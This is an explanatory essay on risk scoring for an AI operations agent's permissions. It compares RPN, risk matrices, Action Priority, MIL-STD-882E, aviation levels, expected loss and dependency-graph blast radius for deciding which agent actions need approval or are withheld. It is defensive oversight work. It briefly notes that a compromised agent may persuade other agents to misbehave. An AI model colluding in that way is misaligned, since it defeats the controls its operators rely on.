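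Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is range compression, where very different risks end up in the same category. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst events are the rarest, Cox found that matrices can lead to decisions worse than random ones. The operations agent's actions follow this pattern, since the two most severe failures have the lowest occurrence scores. The pattern is probably common for agents, because people tend to design systems so that catastrophic mistakes are hard to make.

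Krisper gives an example with a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, a risk of 6. The plane scores 4 and 1, a risk of 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which is a slip, but the plane is worse either way.)

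These methods can underrate severity, but they can also overrate it. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which one ounce of fuel spills five times an hour, while a separate leak loses ten pounds once a week. The US military's MIL-STD-882C matrix would rank the ten-pound leak higher, although the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of how the oil industry uses risk matrices. They reviewed 30 papers that recommended and demonstrated matrices. In one matrix they describe, the top category begins at $20 million, so a loss of that size counts the same as a $50 billion disaster. They also found that small changes to the category boundaries could reorder the risks. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

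The researchers found that five of the 30 papers gave the worst outcomes the lowest scores, while the other 25 gave them the highest. The direction of the scale shouldn't affect the ranking, but it can. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling case in which severe losses ranked ahead of blowout prevention until the researchers reversed the scale.

The operations agent's table has the same fault. If each scale is reversed, so that 1 is the worst score and 10 the best, the lowest product marks the worst failure. The scores for volume deletion change from 10, 2 and 9 to 1, 9 and 2, with a product of 18. Those for the wiki search change from 3, 9 and 8 to 8, 2 and 3, with a product of 48. Volume deletion is now the worst failure on the list, although the judgements behind the scores are the same.

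### The case for keeping the number

Many practitioners know about these problems and still use the RPN. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a report on checks in proton therapy, calculates RPNs but acknowledges that the scores are ordinal judgements by experts rather than measured risks, and calls its framework "semi-quantitative".

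The main defence of the RPN is that it gets people talking. AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), a manual for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, says the important point is "that a discussion is conducted" about the design and its risks. It suggests that teams not use the RPN as their main measure of risk, and it recommends against thresholds. SAE International's 2009 standard, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in Design*, also plays down thresholds. A reader who replied to Wheeler's column made a related point, that arguing over the scoring distracts teams from describing the failures and their causes properly. A meeting that uncovers a failure nobody had considered is useful even if the RPN is wrong. Wheeler himself thinks an analysis before production, when there are no data, is better than nothing.

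Guidance also tells teams to look at severity separately. The older car industry guidance already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure scoring 10, 8 and 3, which can kill a customer, with one scoring 3, 8 and 10, which can only annoy one. Both have an RPN of 240, but a team that followed the older guidance would not have treated them alike.

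There is a mathematical defence too, which is that the scores could stand for real quantities. Many scales are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the underlying quantity by a similar factor. Suppose that each extra point means ten times the harm, ten times the frequency or ten times the chance of slipping through. Multiplying the three quantities then gives a meaningful measure of risk:

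Risk ∝ 10^S × 10^O × 10^D = 10^(S + O + D)

If the scores are logarithmic, multiplying the quantities they represent means adding the scores. Volume deletion, with a total of 21, would then carry ten times the risk of the wiki search, with a total of 20, but the RPN ranks the wiki search higher. In *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept*, Braband (2004) proposed an improved RPN that adds the scores and is based on an explicit model of risk. According to Ciani and colleagues, the international standard for the method has included this sum as an alternative for logarithmic scales since 2018. Multiplying the scores themselves would require proportional anchors, with a severity of 10 meaning ten times the harm of a severity of 1.

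Most published anchors fit neither description. On the occurrence scale in *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, one step can multiply the failure rate by 2 to 10. In the ion-beam study, going from a score of 6 to 7 doubles the frequency, while going from 9 to 10 multiplies it by 24. Severity and detection usually have only verbal descriptions. Even a carefully built logarithmic scale is coarse. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that if each band covers a factor of 10, the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 100.

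### When the threshold acts on its own

These defences are weaker when the number sets a permission. The team still discusses the scores while filling in the table, and with eight rows somebody would surely object to requiring approval for every wiki search while letting volume deletions through without review. But a firm with a much longer table wants the number so that it doesn't have to examine every row, and the more it relies on the number, the less likely anyone is to notice a bad one. When the agent makes the call, the software only checks the action's tier.

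Braband's paper examines a close precedent, an example formula for choosing a control system's level of protection, from a 2015 draft of the industrial security standard IEC 62443-3-2. The formula multiplied likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5, divided the product by a "tolerable" risk of 4 that the draft did not justify, and converted the result into a security level. A threat with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 2 led to level 1, while one scoring 3 and 3 led to level 2. Braband called this dangerous because "the user does not need to think qualitatively about IT security". A permission threshold carries the same danger, and mistakes in it take effect immediately.

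A threshold also means that a single point can decide whether an agent needs approval. Wrongly emailing a customer scored 5 × 5 × 6 = 150, exactly the firm's cut-off for approval. If any of the three scores were one point lower, the agent could send emails without asking. Staff who are tired of approving emails would have a reason to argue for a 4 instead of a 5. Similarly, in experiments with risk matrices, the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how people understand risk, found that people favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do so.

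The cut-offs also let through more of the severe failures than one might expect. An action with a severity of 10 has 100 possible pairs of occurrence and detection scores. Under the firm's rules, 33 of these pairs give an RPN below 150, so the action runs without prior approval. Eight of those give an RPN below 50, so nobody reviews the action afterwards either. With the cut-off of 100 that Gaius uses for automatic repairs, 27 pairs would qualify before its overrides apply. The pairs aren't equally likely in practice, but a rare disaster with a good alarm would be expected to have low scores for both occurrence and detection.

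Checking severity separately is the defence that carries over best to agents, because software can enforce it without a meeting. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* already uses a similar check, sending a failure to a person if it falls in one of the top two severity levels. The car industry's rule for severities of 9 and 10 would likewise catch volume deletion, but it would miss the deletion of a production credential, which has a severity of 8. The product of that action's three scores is 144, so it would still run without approval.

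## Which scoring rule would serve better?

If the firm lowered the threshold for the car industry's severity check from 9 to 7, the check would also catch the credential deletion. Severity would then decide the two most important cases, and the firm might question whether it still needs to multiply the scores. Engineers have several rules that don't use multiplication, and one that does but uses money instead of scores.

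### Ranking by severity first

The simplest change is to write the three scores side by side instead of multiplying them. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, tried this on lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. They subtracted 1 from each score to make it a single digit, then wrote severity, occurrence and detection in that order, so scores of 10, 2 and 2 become 911. Sorting these codes as numbers ranks failures by severity, then occurrence, then detection, using each later score only to break ties.

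The team scored 36 failure modes, and the top tens by RPN and by code had only four in common. The highest RPN was 400, for coaching a patient's breathing when it wasn't necessary. This has a severity of 5, because it makes the treated area larger than it needs to be. The highest code was for treating a patient who should not be having radiotherapy, which has an RPN of only 90. Treating the wrong patient has a severity of 10, but the team considered it rare and easy to catch, so its RPN was only 40. It ranked joint third by code and 31st by RPN.

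The code also solves the relabelling problem. Replacing the ten severity labels with other numbers doesn't change the order, as long as worse failures get higher numbers, because the ranking compares severity first and uses the other two scores only to break ties. The drawback is that those two scores can never outweigh a difference in severity. A failure scoring 10, 1 and 1 (code 900) outranks one scoring 9, 10 and 10 (code 899), even though the first hardly ever happens and is impossible to miss, and the second happens constantly without anyone noticing.

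A code only ranks failures, so the firm still needs severity bands to turn it into permissions. Suppose the firm withholds actions with a severity of 9 or 10, requires approval for 7 and 8, logs 4 to 6, and lets 1 to 3 run automatically. The agent then can't delete storage volumes, needs approval to delete a production credential, and can search the wiki freely.

With severity bands, the result depends heavily on how the analyst describes a failure. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team had given a serious mistake in outlining the tumour an RPN of 120. When they rescored it as a subtler mistake, which does less harm but is more likely and harder to spot, the RPN doubled to 240 but the code fell. Similarly, "deletes the wrong storage volume" could mean an empty scratch disk or the only copy of the customer database. The firm should score the worst volume the credential can reach.

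### The car industry's replacement

The car industry made a milder change. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority (VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). The handbook rates each of the 1,000 combinations of scores High, Medium or Low, with severity counting most, then occurrence, then detection (AIAG and VDA, 2019). SAE International's *J1739* (2021) introduced the same method.

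A High rating obliges the team to improve its controls or write down why they are already adequate. A Medium rating recommends this, and a Low one leaves it to the team. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, stress that the ratings show which failures to act on and don't measure risk. They also set out the part of the table for severities of 9 and 10:

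| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Action Priority ratings can differ sharply from the RPN. Panyukov and colleagues found that a failure with an RPN of 54 can be rated High, while one with an RPN of 420 can be rated Medium. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, gives two sets of scores that both have an RPN of 120. Severity, occurrence and detection scores of 10, 6 and 2 are rated High, while 2, 6 and 10 are rated Low.

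Action Priority improves on RPN for setting permissions, but not enough. Volume deletion, with scores of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for detection, is rated High. With the looser detection score of 3, which only means that an alarm goes off after the deletion, it would be Low. At a severity of 10, 18 of the 100 pairs of occurrence and detection scores are Low, compared with the 33 that avoid prior approval under the firm's RPN cut-offs. The wiki search and the credential deletion are both Medium, so a firm that required approval for Medium actions would again have to approve every wiki search.

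### A method that uses only comparisons

Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, avoid arithmetic on the scores. The team first rates the importance of severity, occurrence and detection, also from 1 to 10. Each failure then gets a risk priority code, and the highest code marks the worst failure:

Code = the lowest of max(11 − importance, score) across the three scores

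Subtracting from 11 reverses the importance scale. If a criterion has an importance of 10, its score counts unchanged. If it has an importance of 1, the maximum is always 10, so the criterion can never lower the code. When two failures tie for the highest code, the one with more scores above that code ranks first.

Franceschini and Galetto applied four sets of importances to four failure modes in the design of a cooling fan, and a different failure mode ranked first under each set. The team therefore still has to decide how much severity matters, but the method makes it state that decision.

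The method can also rank failures very badly. If all three criteria have an importance of 10, the code is the lowest of the three scores. Volume deletion then gets a 2 and ties for last place, because one low score is enough to put a failure at the bottom. With importances of 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 1 for detection, one of the settings in the fan example, the two deletions tie for first place with 6, and the tie-break doesn't separate them. Franceschini and Galetto also suggest a variant that takes the highest value of min(importance, score) across the criteria. With the same importances, it gives volume deletion 10, credential deletion 8 and everything else at most 5, which is nearly a ranking by severity.

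### Severity and authority

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, has a separate procedure for software. It doesn't rely on the probability of failure, because engineers can hardly estimate this for one piece of software and have no past records to base it on. Software tends to be specific to one application, so engineers can't look up a failure rate as they would for a transistor. The standard replaces probability with how much control the software has:

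| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance for a safeguard to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: something else must complete the command, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: supplies information for a person's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
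| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The criticality index in each cell sets how thoroughly developers must check the software. At an index of 1, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at 3 the design analysis as well. At 4 they need to do only safety testing, and at 5 nothing is required. The standard states that the matrix is not an assessment of risk. If developers skip work required at an index of 1, the programme manager must either pay for it or formally consider accepting a high risk.

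This is close to the question about permissions, but in reverse. The standard takes the software's authority as given and works out how much checking it needs. A firm using a language model knows roughly how much checking it can do, and has to work out how much authority that justifies. It can analyse the code around the model, but reading code won't reveal what the model will do with an unfamiliar request. The firm therefore can't fully meet the requirements for an index of 1, which both deletions would have if the agent could carry them out alone. (This treats severities of 9 and 10 as catastrophic and 7 and 8 as critical. The standard's own financial threshold for a catastrophe is $10 million, although it allows tailored definitions with formal approval.)

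Requiring approval isn't enough to move an action to the third row, which also needs several independent safeguards against each hazard. One person clicking "approve" would not qualify, but adding a software check that blocks deletion of any volume still attached to a live server might be a reasonable start.

Defence engineers still use the approach. The US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) is the current edition, and AEDC (2026), an Air Force test complex, uses the same control categories but letters them A to E. However, a 2024 review found 62 gaps in the standard, according to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association.

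### Severity alone

Civil aviation goes further and sets the required care by severity alone. Engineers assign software a development level based on how the failure of the function it supports would affect the aircraft. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for failures with no effect.

Probability comes in only after severity, as a target. A catastrophic failure condition must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in ten million, and a major one less than once in a hundred thousand. A low probability therefore can't justify taking less care over a catastrophic failure, because the probability has to be low on account of the severity.

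An operator could copy the levels but not the targets, because no test of a language model could show an error rate of one in a billion hours. Also, an aircraft needs flight controls, so level A means building them very carefully, whereas a firm can usually do without an agent that deletes storage volumes.

### The worst of several factors

One severity score can hide different kinds of harm. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, propose scoring three kinds separately and keeping the highest:

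R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Confidentiality is how sensitive the data are, irreversibility is how hard it would be to restore the previous state, and scope is how far the effects could spread. Shi and colleagues leave out likelihood because they want the limit to depend on impact alone. A low score on one factor can't cancel a high score on another. Relabelling the scores doesn't change the order either, provided that all three factors use the same scale, so that an 8 for confidentiality is as bad as an 8 for scope.

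The original table underrated the operations agent's reading of records outside its task, with a severity of only 4. Under the rule, if customer data score 8 for confidentiality, this action is as serious as deleting a production credential. More awkwardly, every email would score 10, the same as deleting a storage volume, because Shi and colleagues give sending an email as an example of maximum irreversibility, on the grounds that nobody can unsend it.

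In their full scheme, the software divides a trust score by R. A high ratio lets the action run, a middle one sends it to a person, and a low one blocks it. The trust score again involves multiplication, this time of judgements about matters such as where the agent's information came from. The score can't exceed 1, but their example requires a ratio of 1.2 for safe operation. An action whose R is above about 0.83 (on a scale from 0 to 1) can therefore never reach that ratio, even with the maximum trust score.

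### Expected loss

Severity bands make the wiki search automatic because one stale page wastes only an afternoon. But if this happens 20 times a month, the firm loses ten working days. Any rule based only on the harm of a single failure will leave out this cumulative loss.

Expected loss takes it into account:

Expected monthly loss = calls per month × share that go wrong × cost of each mistake

Unlike scores, these quantities have units and a true zero, so multiplying them makes sense. The criticality number in MIL-STD-1629A is already an expected count of failures, so multiplying it by the cost of one failure also gives an expected cost. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula that banks use for bad loans to agents, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius (everything the action can affect).

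Here are some invented figures for the operations agent, with staff time at $50 an hour:

| Failure mode | Calls a month | Share wrong | Cost of each mistake | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stale wiki page | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Deletes the wrong storage volume | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Reads records outside its task | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | $300 | $1,500 |
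| Emails a customer wrongly | 600 | 1 in 200 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Edits code wrongly on a branch | 400 | 1 in 25 | $50 | $800 |
| Deletes a production credential | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Refunds the wrong customer | 100 | 1 in 100 | $250 | $250 |
| Restarts the wrong staging service | 300 | 1 in 50 | $20 | $120 |

The wiki search ranks first, as it did with the RPN, but these figures also show why approval is the wrong remedy. Approving 2,000 searches at a minute each would take 33 hours a month and cost about $1,700, and it would prevent almost nothing because the approver can't see how old the page is. Approving 20 volume deletions at five minutes each would cost about $83 and save $1,600 if it caught 80% of the mistakes. The firm should require approval for deletions and spend its wiki money on labelling old pages. A permission should depend on how much loss the restriction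 prevents, which can be very different from how much loss the action causes.

The difficulty with expected loss is getting the data. The firm's logs contain the number of calls, and somebody could check a few hundred wiki answers for stale pages. But at 20 deletions a month, an error rate of one in 10,000 means one wrong deletion every 42 years, so the firm's own records can't confirm the rate. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the monthly loss would be $20,000, and volume deletion would rank first by a wide margin. Expected loss is therefore most reliable for frequent, minor failures, which severity bands handle worst.

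An average can also mislead. Wrong deletions cost the firm an average of $2,000 a month, but it will probably pay nothing for decades and then lose a million dollars, which a small firm might not survive.

Some researchers have tried to combine expected loss with the ordinary scores. Ciani and colleagues describe one method that compares failures on severity, occurrence, detection and expected cost. This counts severity and occurrence twice, because expected cost already includes how bad a failure is and how often it happens.

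### The rules compared

The table below applies every rule to the eight actions, using the stricter detection scores for the two deletions. The comparison code is Franceschini and Galetto's, with importances of 10, 5 and 1. The criticality index assumes that a person merges code edits and that refunds settle slowly enough for a separate check to stop them. Each aviation level covers two severity points, from A for 9 and 10 down to E for 1 and 2. The worst-factor scores are illustrative.

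| Failure mode | RPN | Three-digit code | Severity-first tier | Action Priority | Comparison code | Criticality index (1 is strictest) | Aviation level | Worst factor | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale wiki page | 216 | 287 | Automatic | Medium | 3 | 4 | D | 3 | $4,000 |
| Records outside task | 192 | 357 | Logged | Medium | 4 | 3 | D | 8 | $1,500 |
| Wrong storage volume | 180 | 918 | Withheld | High | 6 | 1 | A | 10 | $2,000 |
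| Wrong email | 150 | 445 | Logged | Low | 5 | 3 | C | 10 | $1,200 |
| Production credential | 144 | 718 | Approval | Medium | 6 | 1 | B | 8 | $500 |
| Wrong code edit | 72 | 272 | Automatic | Low | 3 | 4 | D | 2 | $800 |
| Wrong refund | 64 | 333 | Logged | Low | 4 | 3 | D | 6 | $250 |
| Wrong staging service | 24 | 151 | Automatic | Low | 2 | 4 | E | 2 | $120 |

Volume deletion ranks first or joint first under every rule except the RPN and expected loss. The rankings differ most for sending emails and reading records. Both have moderate severity scores, but the firm can't undo either.

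### When detection can't replace prevention

There is a case for withholding volume deletion from an agent even if it gets it right 9,999 times out of 10,000 and an alarm goes off within a minute of a mistake. Suppose a wrong deletion happens with probability p, destroys the data at once, and causes a loss L. The expected loss is p × L. Even a perfect alarm reduces neither p nor L, because it goes off after the data are gone, so only preventing wrong deletions helps.

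Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, prove a more general version. They show that if an operator sets a limit on its worst losses, no amount of detection or rollback can bring an irreversible harm within that limit. They also show that the chance of eventually suffering such a harm is the same under every policy for monitoring the agent as it runs. Their numbers are illustrative, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

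The argument assumes that review cannot intercept the action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the disagreement is about when it holds. It holds for the logged tier, where people read the record afterwards, but not for the approval tier, where a person can refuse the action beforehand. Reviewers in the logged tier could still stop the agent from repeating the mistake. The argument therefore rules out the logged tier for volume deletion, but it doesn't settle whether to require approval or withhold the credential.

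Whether to withhold the credential or require approval depends on how good the approver is. If the agent deletes 20 volumes a month and makes one mistake in 10,000, the chance of losing a volume at least once in ten years is about 21%. An approver who catches 80% of the mistakes reduces it to about 5%. Withholding the credential removes almost all the risk from the agent, but somebody still has to delete old volumes, and people delete the wrong one too. Withholding is safer only if that person makes fewer mistakes than the agent would with an approver checking its work.

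Making the harm reversible is often the best answer. *MIL-STD-882E* lists safety measures from most to least effective, starting with removing the hazard through design. Warning devices come fourth out of five, and procedures and training come last. Under the standard, no amount of training or warning allows engineers to record a hazard as eliminated. For an agent, a prompt that forbids deletion is a procedure and an alarm is a warning device, while a storage system that keeps deleted volumes for a week is a change in design.

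Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a strict tier. Reviewing the log won't undo a wrong email, but at $400 per mistake, the firm may accept a few. Irreversibility matters most when a single failure would cost more than the firm can bear.

### Do severity rules fill the top tier?

Counting the possible scores gives some idea of whether severity rules classify too many actions as dangerous, as is commonly feared. Of the 1,000 combinations, the firm's RPN cut-offs put 389 in the approval or withheld tiers and the severity bands put 400 there, but the number withheld rises from 111 to 200.

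Action Priority can flag fewer failure modes than an RPN threshold. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of scores and found that 3,199 were rated High, while 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100. Including the Medium ratings raised the Action Priority total to 5,275, which removed the advantage. But the simulated scores were spread evenly, as they are in the count of 1,000 combinations, and real scores probably aren't. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's hospital, eight of the 36 failure modes (22%) had a severity of 9 or 10. That share is manageable, although a radiotherapy department probably has more life-threatening failures than a software firm.

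The worry is more serious when analysts score the worst outcome they can imagine. An email could leak the whole customer database, so a cautious analyst might give every email a severity of 10. The remedy, as with bulk deletions, is to split the action into cases by its arguments and score each case separately. A short reply to an existing customer, with no attachment, can then have a lower score than a message that sends a file to a new address, and the software can distinguish the two.

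Dividing actions won't help when an agent's whole job is dangerous. If a database administration agent has 40 actions and 30 of them score 9 or 10, the firm can't withhold all 30 and still have a useful agent. Severity no longer distinguishes between these actions, so the firm needs another way to choose which ones to allow with approval. It could use the later digits of the three-digit code, but they depend on an occurrence score that may be little more than a guess. It would do better to start with the actions it can make reversible.

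## How can the downstream consequences of an action be traced?

Whether the firm can recover from a wrong deletion depends on where it keeps its backups, but the tool call contains only the name of a volume. To score the deletion's severity, an analyst has to work out which database is on the volume, which services read that database, and who suffers when those services stop. Engineers record these links in a dependency graph, a diagram of systems, data, credentials and people with an arrow wherever one can affect another.

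### Drawing the graph

The best place to start is the agent's credentials, because they limit what it can change more reliably than its list of tools does. The analyst lists everything each credential allows the agent to change, then everything that relies on those things, and repeats the second step for each new item.

This produces two kinds of arrow. A "can change" arrow runs from a credential to a volume it can delete, for example. A "relies on" arrow is easy to draw backwards. Billing relies on the customer database, but damage travels from the database to billing, so the arrow has to point at billing. Here is part of the graph for the operations agent's storage credential:

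| From | To | Kind of arrow | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage credential | Staging volume | Can change | The credential allows deletion |
| Storage credential | Production volume | Can change | The credential covers the whole account |
| Production volume | Customer database | Relies on | The volume holds the database's files |
| Production volume | Nightly backup | Relies on | The backup sits on the same volume |
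| Customer database | Billing service | Relies on | Billing looks up each customer's plan |
| Customer database | Support agent | Relies on | A second AI agent answers questions from the records |
| Support agent | Customers | Relies on | Customers act on its answers |

People, other agents and the language model itself belong in the graph because they pass on errors too. Nagaraj and Lee treat a model that many agents share as a common exposure, since one fault in it can affect all of them at once. They also note that a compromised agent may persuade others to misbehave, in which case cutting the technical links between agents won't be enough to contain the problem.

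### The blast radius

An action's blast radius is everything it can affect. To find it, the analyst marks whatever the call changes, then everything one arrow further on, and repeats until there is nothing new to mark. Deleting the staging volume affects only that volume, but deleting the production volume also affects the database, the backup, billing, the support agent and the customers. If the software around the model can't distinguish the two calls, the firm has to assume the larger blast radius for both.

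Some researchers define blast radius differently. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), each resource has a blast-radius value from 0 to 1 and each agent has a budget. An agent can use only resources whose value fits within its remaining budget, and a sub-agent never gets a wider scope or a larger budget than its parent. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent therefore can't do more damage than that sub-agent's limits allow, if the values are set sensibly. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines the blast radius between two actions by how far apart their resources are in a company's hierarchy, weighted by sensitivity. This measure can't replace a severity score, because the blast radius between reading a database and deleting it is zero when both actions involve the same resource.

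The number of affected nodes is a poor measure of severity. Losing 30 internal dashboards may matter less than losing one customer database, so the analyst also needs to estimate how much harm each loss would do and how likely it is.

### Adding probabilities and costs

The expected loss of an action adds up the possible damage across the graph:

Expected loss = sum over all nodes of (chance that damage reaches the node × cost of that damage)

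Suppose the operations agent's task is to delete a staging volume, which costs 2 units because someone later has to rebuild the test data. In 1% of calls it deletes the production volume by mistake. If the firm keeps a separate backup, the mistake costs 40 units, mostly for the outage while staff restore the data. If the backup is on the same volume, the mistake costs 400 units.

- Separate backup: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40 = 2.38
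- Backup on the same volume: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 400 = 5.98

The only difference in the graph is the arrow from the production volume to the backup, which adds 360 units of damage. The worst loss rises from 40 to 400 and the expected loss is two and a half times as large, although the action's name, arguments and error rate are the same. The real deletion at PocketOS, a software company, followed much the same pattern.

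The graph also helps the firm to compare remedies:

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Backup on the same volume | 5.98 | 400 |
| The same, with an approver who catches 80% of mistakes | About 2.8 | 400 |
| Separate backup | 2.38 | 40 |
| Credential that works only on staging | 1.98 | 2 |

Requiring approval lowers the expected loss nearly as much as moving the backup, but it leaves the worst-case loss at 400. Limiting the credential is better than either.

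### Backups, shared causes and loops

With a backup, the firm loses its data only if both copies fail. Following arrows won't capture this, because it marks a node as damaged as soon as damage arrives by any route. The analyst therefore adds a node for "both copies lost" and counts it only when both have failed. If one separate backup in 20 is unusable, the chance of losing both copies is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. This adds 0.0005 × 360 = 0.18 to the expected loss, for a total of 2.56.

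Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the copies fail independently. If one credential can delete both copies, they don't fail independently, even if they are in different buildings. The chance of losing both could then be close to 1% instead of 0.05%.

Shared causes lower the chance of damage when there are two routes to it. If billing fails when either of two services fails, and each fails independently 10% of the time, the chance that billing fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. If both services fail only when a shared database fails, which happens 10% of the time, the chance is 10%. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate the risk from parallel routes and underestimate the risk in systems with backups. The second mistake is worse because it can make a catastrophic action look safe.

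The graph can also contain loops. Billing both reads from and writes to the customer database, so each can damage the other. Loops don't affect the blast radius, because the analyst marks each node only once, but a careless calculation of probabilities will keep feeding a node's risk back into itself. One solution is to simulate the graph thousands of times, choosing at random which arrows pass on damage and counting how often each node is damaged. *Recursive Governance* instead "unrolls" loops between agents, making a separate copy of an agent for each pass around the loop and limiting the number of passes.

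### Rehearsing an action before it runs

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system that estimates an action's blast radius just before the action runs. A language model proposes repairs to a failing web application, choosing from five kinds of action, such as restarting a service or rolling back a configuration. The system tries each proposal on a simplified copy of the application, using the last five minutes of measurements, and simulates the next 60 seconds. It then calculates:

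Blast radius (B) = sum over services within three arrows of (share of traffic × share of simulated time spent degraded)

A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. The system then combines the blast radius with reversibility (r), which ranges from 0.1 for a restart to 0.9 for a configuration rollback:

Rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ the largest B among the proposals) × (1 − r)

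A repair runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person. Cai and colleagues tested this on a social-network application with five kinds of fault, running each 100 times. When the model's repairs ran unchecked, they degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services. The full system reduced this to 5.2% and raised the recovery rate from 64% to 87.4%, while sending 35% of actions to a person. More than half of the reduction in damage came from restricting the model to five kinds of action, which lowered the figure to 14.2% without simulation.

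A higher threshold improves safety but slows the work and takes more staff time. When Cai and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%. But the recovery rate also fell, from 94% to 65%, and the share of actions needing a person rose from 5% to 80%.

Under the formula, a configuration rollback always runs automatically, however many services it would harm, because its reversibility of 0.9 means its confidence cannot fall below 0.9. If the model proposes only one repair, that repair's blast radius is the largest, so its confidence equals its reversibility and the graph does not affect the decision. Comparing the blast radius with a fixed limit would avoid both problems.

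### Scoring a network of agents

*Recursive Governance* applies the same idea to a bank with many agents that use one another's outputs. Each agent first gets a risk score:

R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy is 1 if a person approves every action, 3 if a person reviews the logs daily, and 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20, so R can't exceed 38. Agents scoring 28.5 or more are in the top risk tier, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in the middle, and the rest are in the lowest. The bank uses these tiers to set how thoroughly it tests an agent before using it. A top-tier agent must be tested with hostile prompts and provide at least 500 samples of its written reasoning, while an agent in the lowest tier needs only checks on its outputs.

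Setting permissions by this score would be circular, as it is with residual scores, because the oversight an agent already has lowers the score. For example, an agent might have an impact of 9 and four irreversible tools, such as wire transfers. If a person approves every action, it scores 0.6 × 9 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4, which puts it in the lowest tier. If nobody reviews its actions, it scores 35, which puts it in the top tier. No agent with an autonomy of 1 can leave the lowest tier, because its score can't exceed 14.

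The formula makes more sense for deciding how much testing an agent needs under its current oversight, provided the bank recalculates the score whenever that oversight changes. To set permissions, the bank could fix autonomy at 5 for every agent to get closer to an inherent score. It would also have to revise the impact scale, because a 10 means write access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation, so oversight lowers the impact score too.

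The cap on the tool score is also less protective than it sounds. Forty read-only internal tools still add 8 points, which raises an agent with an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 4 from 9.6 to 17.6 and puts it in the middle tier.

### Blocking everything downstream

The graph in *Recursive Governance* has an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails a behavioural test, the software blocks any agent that has a failed or blocked agent upstream. It does not use an agent's own risk score to decide this, because the bank's most important agents would then be permanently blocked. Each failed agent upstream adds 15 points to a separate severity score and each blocked one adds 5, which shows reviewers how exposed an agent is to the failure.

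The paper proves that the blocked agents are exactly the descendants of the failed ones, meaning those that can be reached from a failed agent by following arrows (leaving out any that failed their own tests). Every such descendant is blocked because it has a failed agent upstream. Conversely, if the software has blocked an agent that passed its own test, there must be a failed or blocked agent upstream of it. If that agent is only blocked, there must be another failed or blocked agent further upstream, and so on. The graph is finite and has no loops, so this search has to end, and it can only end at a failed agent because a blocked agent always has another failed or blocked agent upstream.

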